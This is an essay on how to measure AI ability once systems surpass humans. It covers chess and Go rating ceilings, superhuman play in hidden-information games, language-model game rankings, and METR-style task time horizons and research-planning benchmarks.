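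Regan's intrinsic ratings, which put the 1997 Deep Blue at 2850, come from a model that uses the judge's evaluations to predict how likely a player is to choose each legal move. The predictions also depend on a few numbers that describe the player's skill. Regan adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit the player's actual moves as closely as possible, then converts the result into an Elo rating using games by people whose ratings he already knows.

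The difficulty of the positions matters here too. Regan's measure of how clearly the best move stands out is 53.3% for typical human games and 49% for games between computers. An engine therefore faces more close choices than a human, so simply counting how often each agrees with the judge would underrate the engine.

### Guesses about the top of the scale

Regan's method also gives an estimated rating for perfect chess. His curve relates players' ratings to how much their moves lose by a chess engine's evaluation, and he extended it to zero loss. With Rybka 3 as the engine, this gave a rating of 3570. Adding a second engine, Houdini, suggested a figure below 3500, as he reported in *The New Chess World Champion*. His separate argument from draws put the ceiling under 3700, and another line of reasoning suggested 4000 to 4500.

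I don't think the figure of 3570 is very reliable. The curve is based on games by humans rated 2000 to 2700, so the estimate lies almost 900 points beyond the data. Also, a player who made no errors by Rybka 3's standards would just play like Rybka 3. In 2014 Regan rated Komodo, a later and stronger champion, at only about 3300.

Later engines have ratings above his lower estimates, but each rating list sets its own scale, so the gains between versions are better evidence. Stockfish gained 150 points between versions 8 and 11 and 94 between versions 16 and 19. Adding both to Komodo's 3300 gives 3544, excluding any gains between versions 11 and 16, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. The sum mixes different test conditions, but it makes a ceiling of 3500 or 3570 hard to believe. The estimate of 3700 is less clearly wrong, because it concerned results against any opponent, and nobody has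 tested today's engines against a perfect opponent.

Go players have traditionally measured this distance in handicap stones. In the forum thread that xela started on the BlueSpot games, one contributor recalled a remark that he thought came from Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century. The player said that against God he would be unsure of the result with two stones, quite sure of winning with three, and willing to bet his life on the game with four. Another contributor remembered professionals saying they would always win with three stones, or perhaps four.

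Professionals usually lose fast games to imperfect engines with a two-stone handicap, and have lost with as many as five stones. This suggests that the old guesses of how many stones they would need against a perfect player may be too low for fast games. But Shin won his match with two stones when he had hours to think, so the guesses may still be about right for slow games. Even so, two stones now looks like the least a professional would need against a perfect player.

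The question also needs a stricter definition of perfection. A perfect player who gives two stones starts from a lost position, as Leela's odds bots do, so any move counts as perfect. To win, it would also have to know which moves humans find hardest to answer.

### Why perfect play may hardly change the score

Many inferior moves in chess don't change the result, because a player can be somewhat worse and still draw. Draws therefore limit a perfect player's rating lead, just as they limit the leads between engines. Suppose a strong engine plays a perfect opponent from a balanced position and never wins. If the engine loses one game in twenty and draws the rest, the perfect player's lead is only 17 rating points, and if it loses one in five, the lead is 70. Two engines could therefore differ greatly in how often they choose the best move and still score almost the same against perfect play.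 Go offers more room for improvement, because it normally has no draws and a one-point mistake can lose the game. Draws are also rare in shogi, where Regan gives a rate under 2%.

In checkers, the difference between perfect play and a very good human can be small. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996) wrote in *CHINOOK The World Man-Machine Checkers Champion* that Marion Tinsley, the world champion, was "as close to perfection as is possible in a human". *Checkers Is Solved* counts three losses for him from 1950 to 1991, while Schaeffer's account of the London match implies five. In 1990 Tinsley won one and drew 13 of 14 exhibition games against Chinook, the program built by Schaeffer's team. The University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship* records that he then beat it in London by four wins to two, with 33 draws. He withdrew from a rematch in 1994 because of illness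 and died eight months later, so it was never settled which was better.

Tinsley's score in London put him 18 rating points ahead of Chinook. A perfect player in Chinook's place who drew the four games Chinook lost and matched its other results would have won the match with two wins and 37 draws, a lead of 18 points over Tinsley. The margin of error on that lead is about 25 points, so nobody could have told from the result of 39 games that one of the players was perfect.

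## Retiring a game and moving to a harder test

Handicap games and engine rating lists keep a game useful as a test after humans can no longer beat the best programs. IBM and DeepMind instead retired Deep Blue and AlphaGo from competition.

### How IBM and DeepMind stopped

IBM turned down Kasparov's request for a third match and retired Deep Blue within months of the second. The company held that the machine had done what it was built to do. IBM's next public contests were in other fields. AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) describes Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and Project Debater, which IBM began in 2012 to take on expert human debaters. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the magazine that Deep Blue only played chess, and that even a small change in the rules would have meant building a new system. On that view, another match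 would have taught IBM's researchers little about anything but chess.

Kasparov, the loudest critic, suspected that a human had helped the machine, demanded its logs and wanted a rematch. IBM denied cheating and later published the logs. Campbell says Kasparov came to accept that computers were bound to win eventually. Schaeffer and Plaat made the better objection that a single short match hadn't shown Deep Blue to be stronger than the best humans. Because IBM retired the machine, no further matches could settle the question.

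DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, right after it beat Ke Jie 3–0. DeepMind had more reason than IBM to consider the contest over, since AlphaGo had already won all 60 of its online games. Demis Hassabis said the team would turn to harder scientific problems, such as finding treatments for diseases and cutting energy use. He and his colleague John Jumper later shared in a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

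But DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outside researchers could not test it after its withdrawal, whether by playing it with handicap stones or by training an opponent to exploit it. Five years later, Wang and colleagues found the ring weakness in KataGo and two other programs, and AlphaGo may well have had it too.

DeepMind kept testing its Go systems after AlphaGo Master retired as the best player in the world. Within five months, in October 2017, it reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten Master 89–11. That score implies a gap of over 300 rating points, which no match against a human could have shown.

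### What chess would have missed

If everyone had stopped testing chess programs in May 1997, the record would end with a machine roughly level with the world champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces later progress on the Swedish rating list, SSDF. In 2006 the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above Kasparov's highest rating of 2851, and by July 2020 the top engine was rated 3558.

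The comparison with Kasparov mixes two rating pools, but both engine ratings come from the same list. They differ by 656 points, so the later engine should score about 98% against the earlier one. Some of that gain came from the testers' switch to faster computers.

Engines also seem to have improved about as fast after passing humans as before. AI Impacts rates the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, which makes the average gain about 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then to 2020. The 1957 figure comes from a diagram with no stated source, so the comparison is only weak evidence that chess programs were not close to their limit when they beat the champion.

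Deep Blue's retirement did little harm to this record because other programmers kept writing engines and volunteers kept rating them. The loss would have been large only if they had all stopped when IBM did.

Some of the later progress in chess came from research on Go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how researchers turned to Go after Deep Blue's win. Chess programs relied on minimax, which tries every move and assumes the best reply, but this worked poorly in Go. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which deliberately samples only some lines of play. DeepMind later combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo, then brought the combination to chess with AlphaZero. Chess testers were still running their rating lists, so they could see how strong the new kind of engine was.

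### Why move to another game

One argument for moving to a harder test is that researchers should work where systems still fail. According to Plaat, Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo, and experts expected them to need at least another decade to reach grandmaster level. At that stage, a few dozen games could be enough to show that a new idea worked. In chess today, Stockfish's developers may need 80,000 games to confirm that a patch gains two rating points.

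A new game can also test a skill that the old one doesn't, such as playing with hidden information. Chess and Go players see the whole board, so the position alone determines which moves are best. When players hide the strength of their pieces from each other, the value of an attack also depends on what the player would have done with other pieces. If a player attacks only with strong pieces, opponents will learn to retreat from every attack, and the player can then profit by attacking with weak pieces too. Good play therefore usually involves some randomness.

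The amount of hidden information also matters. A Texas hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 hands, few enough for a program to consider them all. The board game Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). The best methods for poker require too much computation at that size.

Adding players also tests cooperation. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. In dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game, two players team up against a third. Sokota and colleagues applied their methods to both games and beat the previous best programs. In games like these, a player's results depend partly on the partner, so they can't be predicted from that player's rating alone.

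### Stratego, Fog of War chess and Generals.io

Researchers have recently reported superhuman play in three games with hidden information. Each system had to beat leading human players, so the results can be compared with the early matches in chess.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind and others had spent years and millions of dollars in computing on the game without overtaking the best humans.

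Sokota and colleagues trained their program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. It learned by playing itself. One network arranges the pieces, a second chooses moves and a third predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos generates likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its options against them and shifts towards the moves that did best.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, for a score of 85%. The games were spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and look for weaknesses, and he knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, thought that Ataraxos had a large handicap because only its opponent could adapt. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

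The match was therefore partly a test of exploitability, but a mild one, because twenty games give a human far less practice than the adversary had against KataGo.

In Fog of War chess, the pieces move as in chess, but players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. It samples a few hundred of these and works out a strategy that the opponent would find hard to exploit. To keep the calculation manageable, it ignores positions that matter only in long chains of "I think that you think" reasoning. It then chooses at random from at most three moves.

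Obscuro beat the player ranked first on Chess.com 16–4, with three minutes per side plus two seconds a move. They played over two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. Against players rated 1450 to 2006, Obscuro scored 97–3. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 other games because of disconnections, early departures and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose.

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the cells near their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for seven days on four graphics cards and ran it on a laptop (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Both sides can make only one move every half second, so the agent couldn't win by acting more often than a human, as critics said AlphaStar had done in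 StarCraft.

Over two months, the agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and finished first in all ten weekly standings. The standings are weaker evidence than they sound, because the site subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each player's rating, and that margin shrinks as the player completes more games. Straka and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period. The agent came first under every setting they tried, with an Elo lead of 137 to 156 points, but the setting that gave most weight to recent games left a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong. The agent's results against the two strongest humans are clearer.

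| Game | Human opponent | System's score | Implied lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 17 out of 20 | 301 | 85 |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16 out of 20 | 241 | 97 |
| Generals.io | Mithraaaa | 189 out of 256 | 180 | 25 |
| Generals.io | shimatetsu | 32 out of 50 | 100 | 51 |

The last two columns are in rating points and come from the usual formula. The standard errors assume independent games, which is doubtful because the humans could learn as they played.

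### How soon the ceiling returns

All four opponents still scored points against the machine, so each lead is finite, but that may not last. Obscuro scored 85.1% in a 1,000-game match against the best earlier program, which Zhang and Sandholm published in 2021. That score corresponds to a gain of about 302 rating points. If the next program gains as much again and the gains carry over to games against humans, the top human would be expected to score about 4%, and the program would have a 42% chance of winning a 20-game match 20–0.

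In Generals.io, games against other programs can no longer measure the agent's strength, although games against the best humans still can. The agent beat Human.exe, the strongest program with hand-written rules, 13–0. It also beat the previous best learning program 22–1, and its only loss came from a connection failure.

Hidden information may also keep even a perfect player from scoring 100% against weaker opponents. Zhang and Sandholm point out that a perfect player of Fog of War chess must sometimes lose to an opponent who moves at random. Nobody knows the highest score a perfect player could reach, so Obscuro's 97% against ordinary players could leave room for improvement or already be close to the limit. Luck keeps the ratings finite by giving the weaker side some wins, but it also limits how large a lead can become, much as draws do in chess.

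Obscuro also gains less from each doubling of its thinking time. In games against itself, going from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second added 45 points, while going from 8 to 16 seconds added only 16 points.

The low cost of these systems is another reason to expect that a new game won't be a useful test for long. A well-funded effort fell short at Stratego, but once researchers found a better method, a few thousand dollars was enough. Straka and colleagues used some of the same ideas in Generals.io. Once a method works for one game with hidden information, other games of that kind may be easy to master.

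### What a change of game costs

The first drawback of changing games is that new results are hard to compare with old ones. Ataraxos's 301-point lead over Niemeijer in Stratego and AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish 8 in chess are both Elo differences, but comparing them doesn't show which program is better or which advance was greater. An Elo difference predicts the score between two players of the same game, and the same improvement in skill produces a smaller difference in games where luck has more influence. Sokota and colleagues say that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess, so a 301-point lead may be harder to achieve in Stratego.

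Researchers may also choose games they expect their systems to win. Zhang and Sandholm could use Stockfish to evaluate positions in Fog of War chess because the game resembles ordinary chess. The lists of possible positions were also small enough to store. They acknowledge that their techniques wouldn't work directly on some more complex games. Straka and colleagues chose Generals.io partly because it is simple enough to train on a single graphics card.

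These are sensible reasons for choosing a research project, but they make it hard to treat each victory as more difficult than the last. The human opposition also differs, since the best player in a small community probably sets a lower standard. Chess.com listed 19,150 active Fog of War players in April 2025, and 14,616 people and bots played ranked Generals.io games during the agent's two months there. Chess has many millions of players and a long tradition of professional training.

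DeepMind's work on Stratego is a counterexample, because the game was too hard for a well-funded team. It would be easier to judge how much this selection matters if researchers announced in advance which games they would attempt and reported their failures. Otherwise, researchers may stop publishing about a game that no team can master.

The third objection, which Campbell made about Deep Blue, is that winning a game shows only that a program can play that game. Obscuro plays only Fog of War chess, and some of its skill comes from Stockfish. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluations with a simple count of material and visible squares, the full program scored 81.9% against the simplified version. That version still scored 55% against the best earlier program, so the new search method helped too.

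Ataraxos has a better claim to generality. Sokota and colleagues used the same methods in four games. One was Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego, in which their program won four 50-game series against three of the top four players. The team showed that its method is general, but each game needed its own training, so none of the trained programs is general.

### Language models in old games

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can attempt any game whose rules and positions fit into text, so researchers can test the same model on many games. Old games that no longer reveal differences in strength between specialised engines may still reveal them between these general-purpose systems.

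Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, runs such a competition, Game Arena. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 39 models in ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, bargaining and a team word game. By November the models had completed 147,015 matches, some of which consisted of 100 poker hands.

A Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings, giving each game the same total weight so that the most-played ones don't dominate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 356, while the lowest-rated model had 78. The top model would be expected to score about 88% against the bottom one, so no model is close to beating all the others every time.

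Game Arena limits its costs by choosing which matches to run. Every few minutes, its software calculates a confidence level for which of two models is better at a game. Once that level passes 95%, the software starts to reduce the number of further matches between them. Pairs of models within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of the maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. The competition needed 62% fewer matches than a schedule that gave every pair the maximum. It still cost $1.44 million, nearly three quarters of which went on poker.

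Chess remained a useful test here. It took 8,838 of a possible 28,440 matches, which suggests that the order of many pairs soon became clear. Two of the other games, checkers and Four in a Row (also called Connect Four), are solved. In Four in a Row, testers could also grade every move against perfect play, as Kong and colleagues did.

This design reduces the loss of continuity because new models join the existing pool, and models that haven't changed keep the scale consistent. After 16 models joined an initial group of 23, none of the unchanged models moved by more than one place relative to the others. The ratings are less stable. GPT-5.5 fell from first place with 311 points to fifth with 284, though the organisers had also retested eight models with updated software.

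A single rating still hides differences between games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first group, at 247 and 243. Opus 5 was better at most of the board games, while Sol won their poker contest 118–82 and did better at bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues add that all the ratings depend on the choice of models and games. The ratings also don't show how any model compares with a human player.

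### Tasks in place of opponents

Most work that people want from AI is not a game. A programmer fixing a bug has no opponent, and two good solutions may be hard to rank. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead times people on the same tasks it gives to models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

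The calculation is close to a performance rating, with tasks in place of opponents. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, a simple version is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The logarithm of the human time takes the place of the opponent's rating, so the time horizon is a kind of break-even rating for tasks.

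It also has the same ceiling effect. If a model completes every task, the best-fitting horizon is infinite. METR (2026) reported in January that its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. By March the problem was worse. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is much further from the estimate than the lower bound, as one would expect when a model fails few of the tasks.

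METR responded by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that pace, if a harder set used tasks that took people ten times as long as the models' current horizon, the models would catch up in about a year. Each task would take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At $119 an hour, a rate used in another recent study, a single human attempt would cost about $32,000.

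### Problems with human time as a scale

The time people take on a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

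The human times are uncertain too. METR's standard analysis averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical workers, by the usual difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better for estimating the rate of progress than for measuring exactly how long a task a model can handle.

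Elo ratings have an advantage here because a 100-point lead predicts a score of 64% anywhere on the scale. For AI in general, however, Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no available measure has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so claims that progress is exponential or slowing depend on what the researcher measures.

Benchmark results also may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with data from inside AI companies. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred those estimates from a general index of model ability instead of using METR's direct measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But a gap this large is hard to explain by the conversion alone, and real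 work is usually less tidy than a benchmark task.

METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human judges can still see these failures. If models become better than the judges, evaluators will have the same problem Ismail had when top chess engines were stronger than the engine scoring them.

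### Beating the experts at designing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure how well models plan research. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data, and recruited 24 human experts. The model or expert decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one data-centre graphics card.

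On each problem, the best expert attempt sets the standard. The main measure is a ratio of computing time:

Compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

Since two attempts rarely end with the same score, the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. If an expert finishes after 40 hours and a model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It is probably better than the expert standard on these problems, but by an uncertain amount. The comparison is fairly strict because it compares a model's average over several attempts with the best human attempt.

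The design delays the ceiling effect but doesn't remove it. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems where scores much better than the experts' are possible. But once a model passes the expert's final score, further improvement doesn't change its multiplier. In the example above, a model that went on to do five times as well would still get a multiplier of 2.

To get round this, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and use that model's results to convert the answer back to the human scale, like a chain of results in a rating pool. The figure of 2.3 therefore depends on a comparison between two AI systems as well as a comparison with people.

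Progress on the same attempts looks much slower when measured by final scores. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, while the final score relative to the expert's, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish likewise looked much larger in thinking time than in rating points. When extra time brings diminishing returns, a small improvement in the result can correspond to a large saving in time.

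Clear scoring seems to help the models a great deal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems. The experts could also see the score when they worked, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with them under equal conditions. But the drops are large, and researchers outside a benchmark often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

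TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a wholly new component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from people. It may have more to do with what a 40-hour test can reveal.

### Which response works without a game

Handicaps carry over best to harder tests as limits on time or computing. Most work has no equivalent of a missing knight, but testers can always measure how much less time one system needs to match another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how this works without an opponent. Participants received one of two AI models at random and spent eight hours making a program run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved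 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The method works even if both models are better than any human, but it requires a score that both can reach. Here that score was the program's running time. For an essay or a research plan, testers would first have to agree on when two results were equally good.

Systems can also be rated against one another if there is a way to decide which did better. In chess, the rules determine the winner. Open-ended tasks need a score or a judge, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a judge's preferences measures what the judge prefers. A judge who can't follow the work may choose the more persuasive answer over the better one. More comparisons would then make the ratings more precise without correcting the error.

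Researchers can move to a harder test as long as someone can write one, but human results to compare it with become scarce. METR can time people on tasks that take a day, but not on tasks that no person can finish. Jaffe and Sherburn could still score such tasks and compare models by the computing time each needs, provided a computer can check the result. That would show which model was ahead, and by what factor, without needing a human result.
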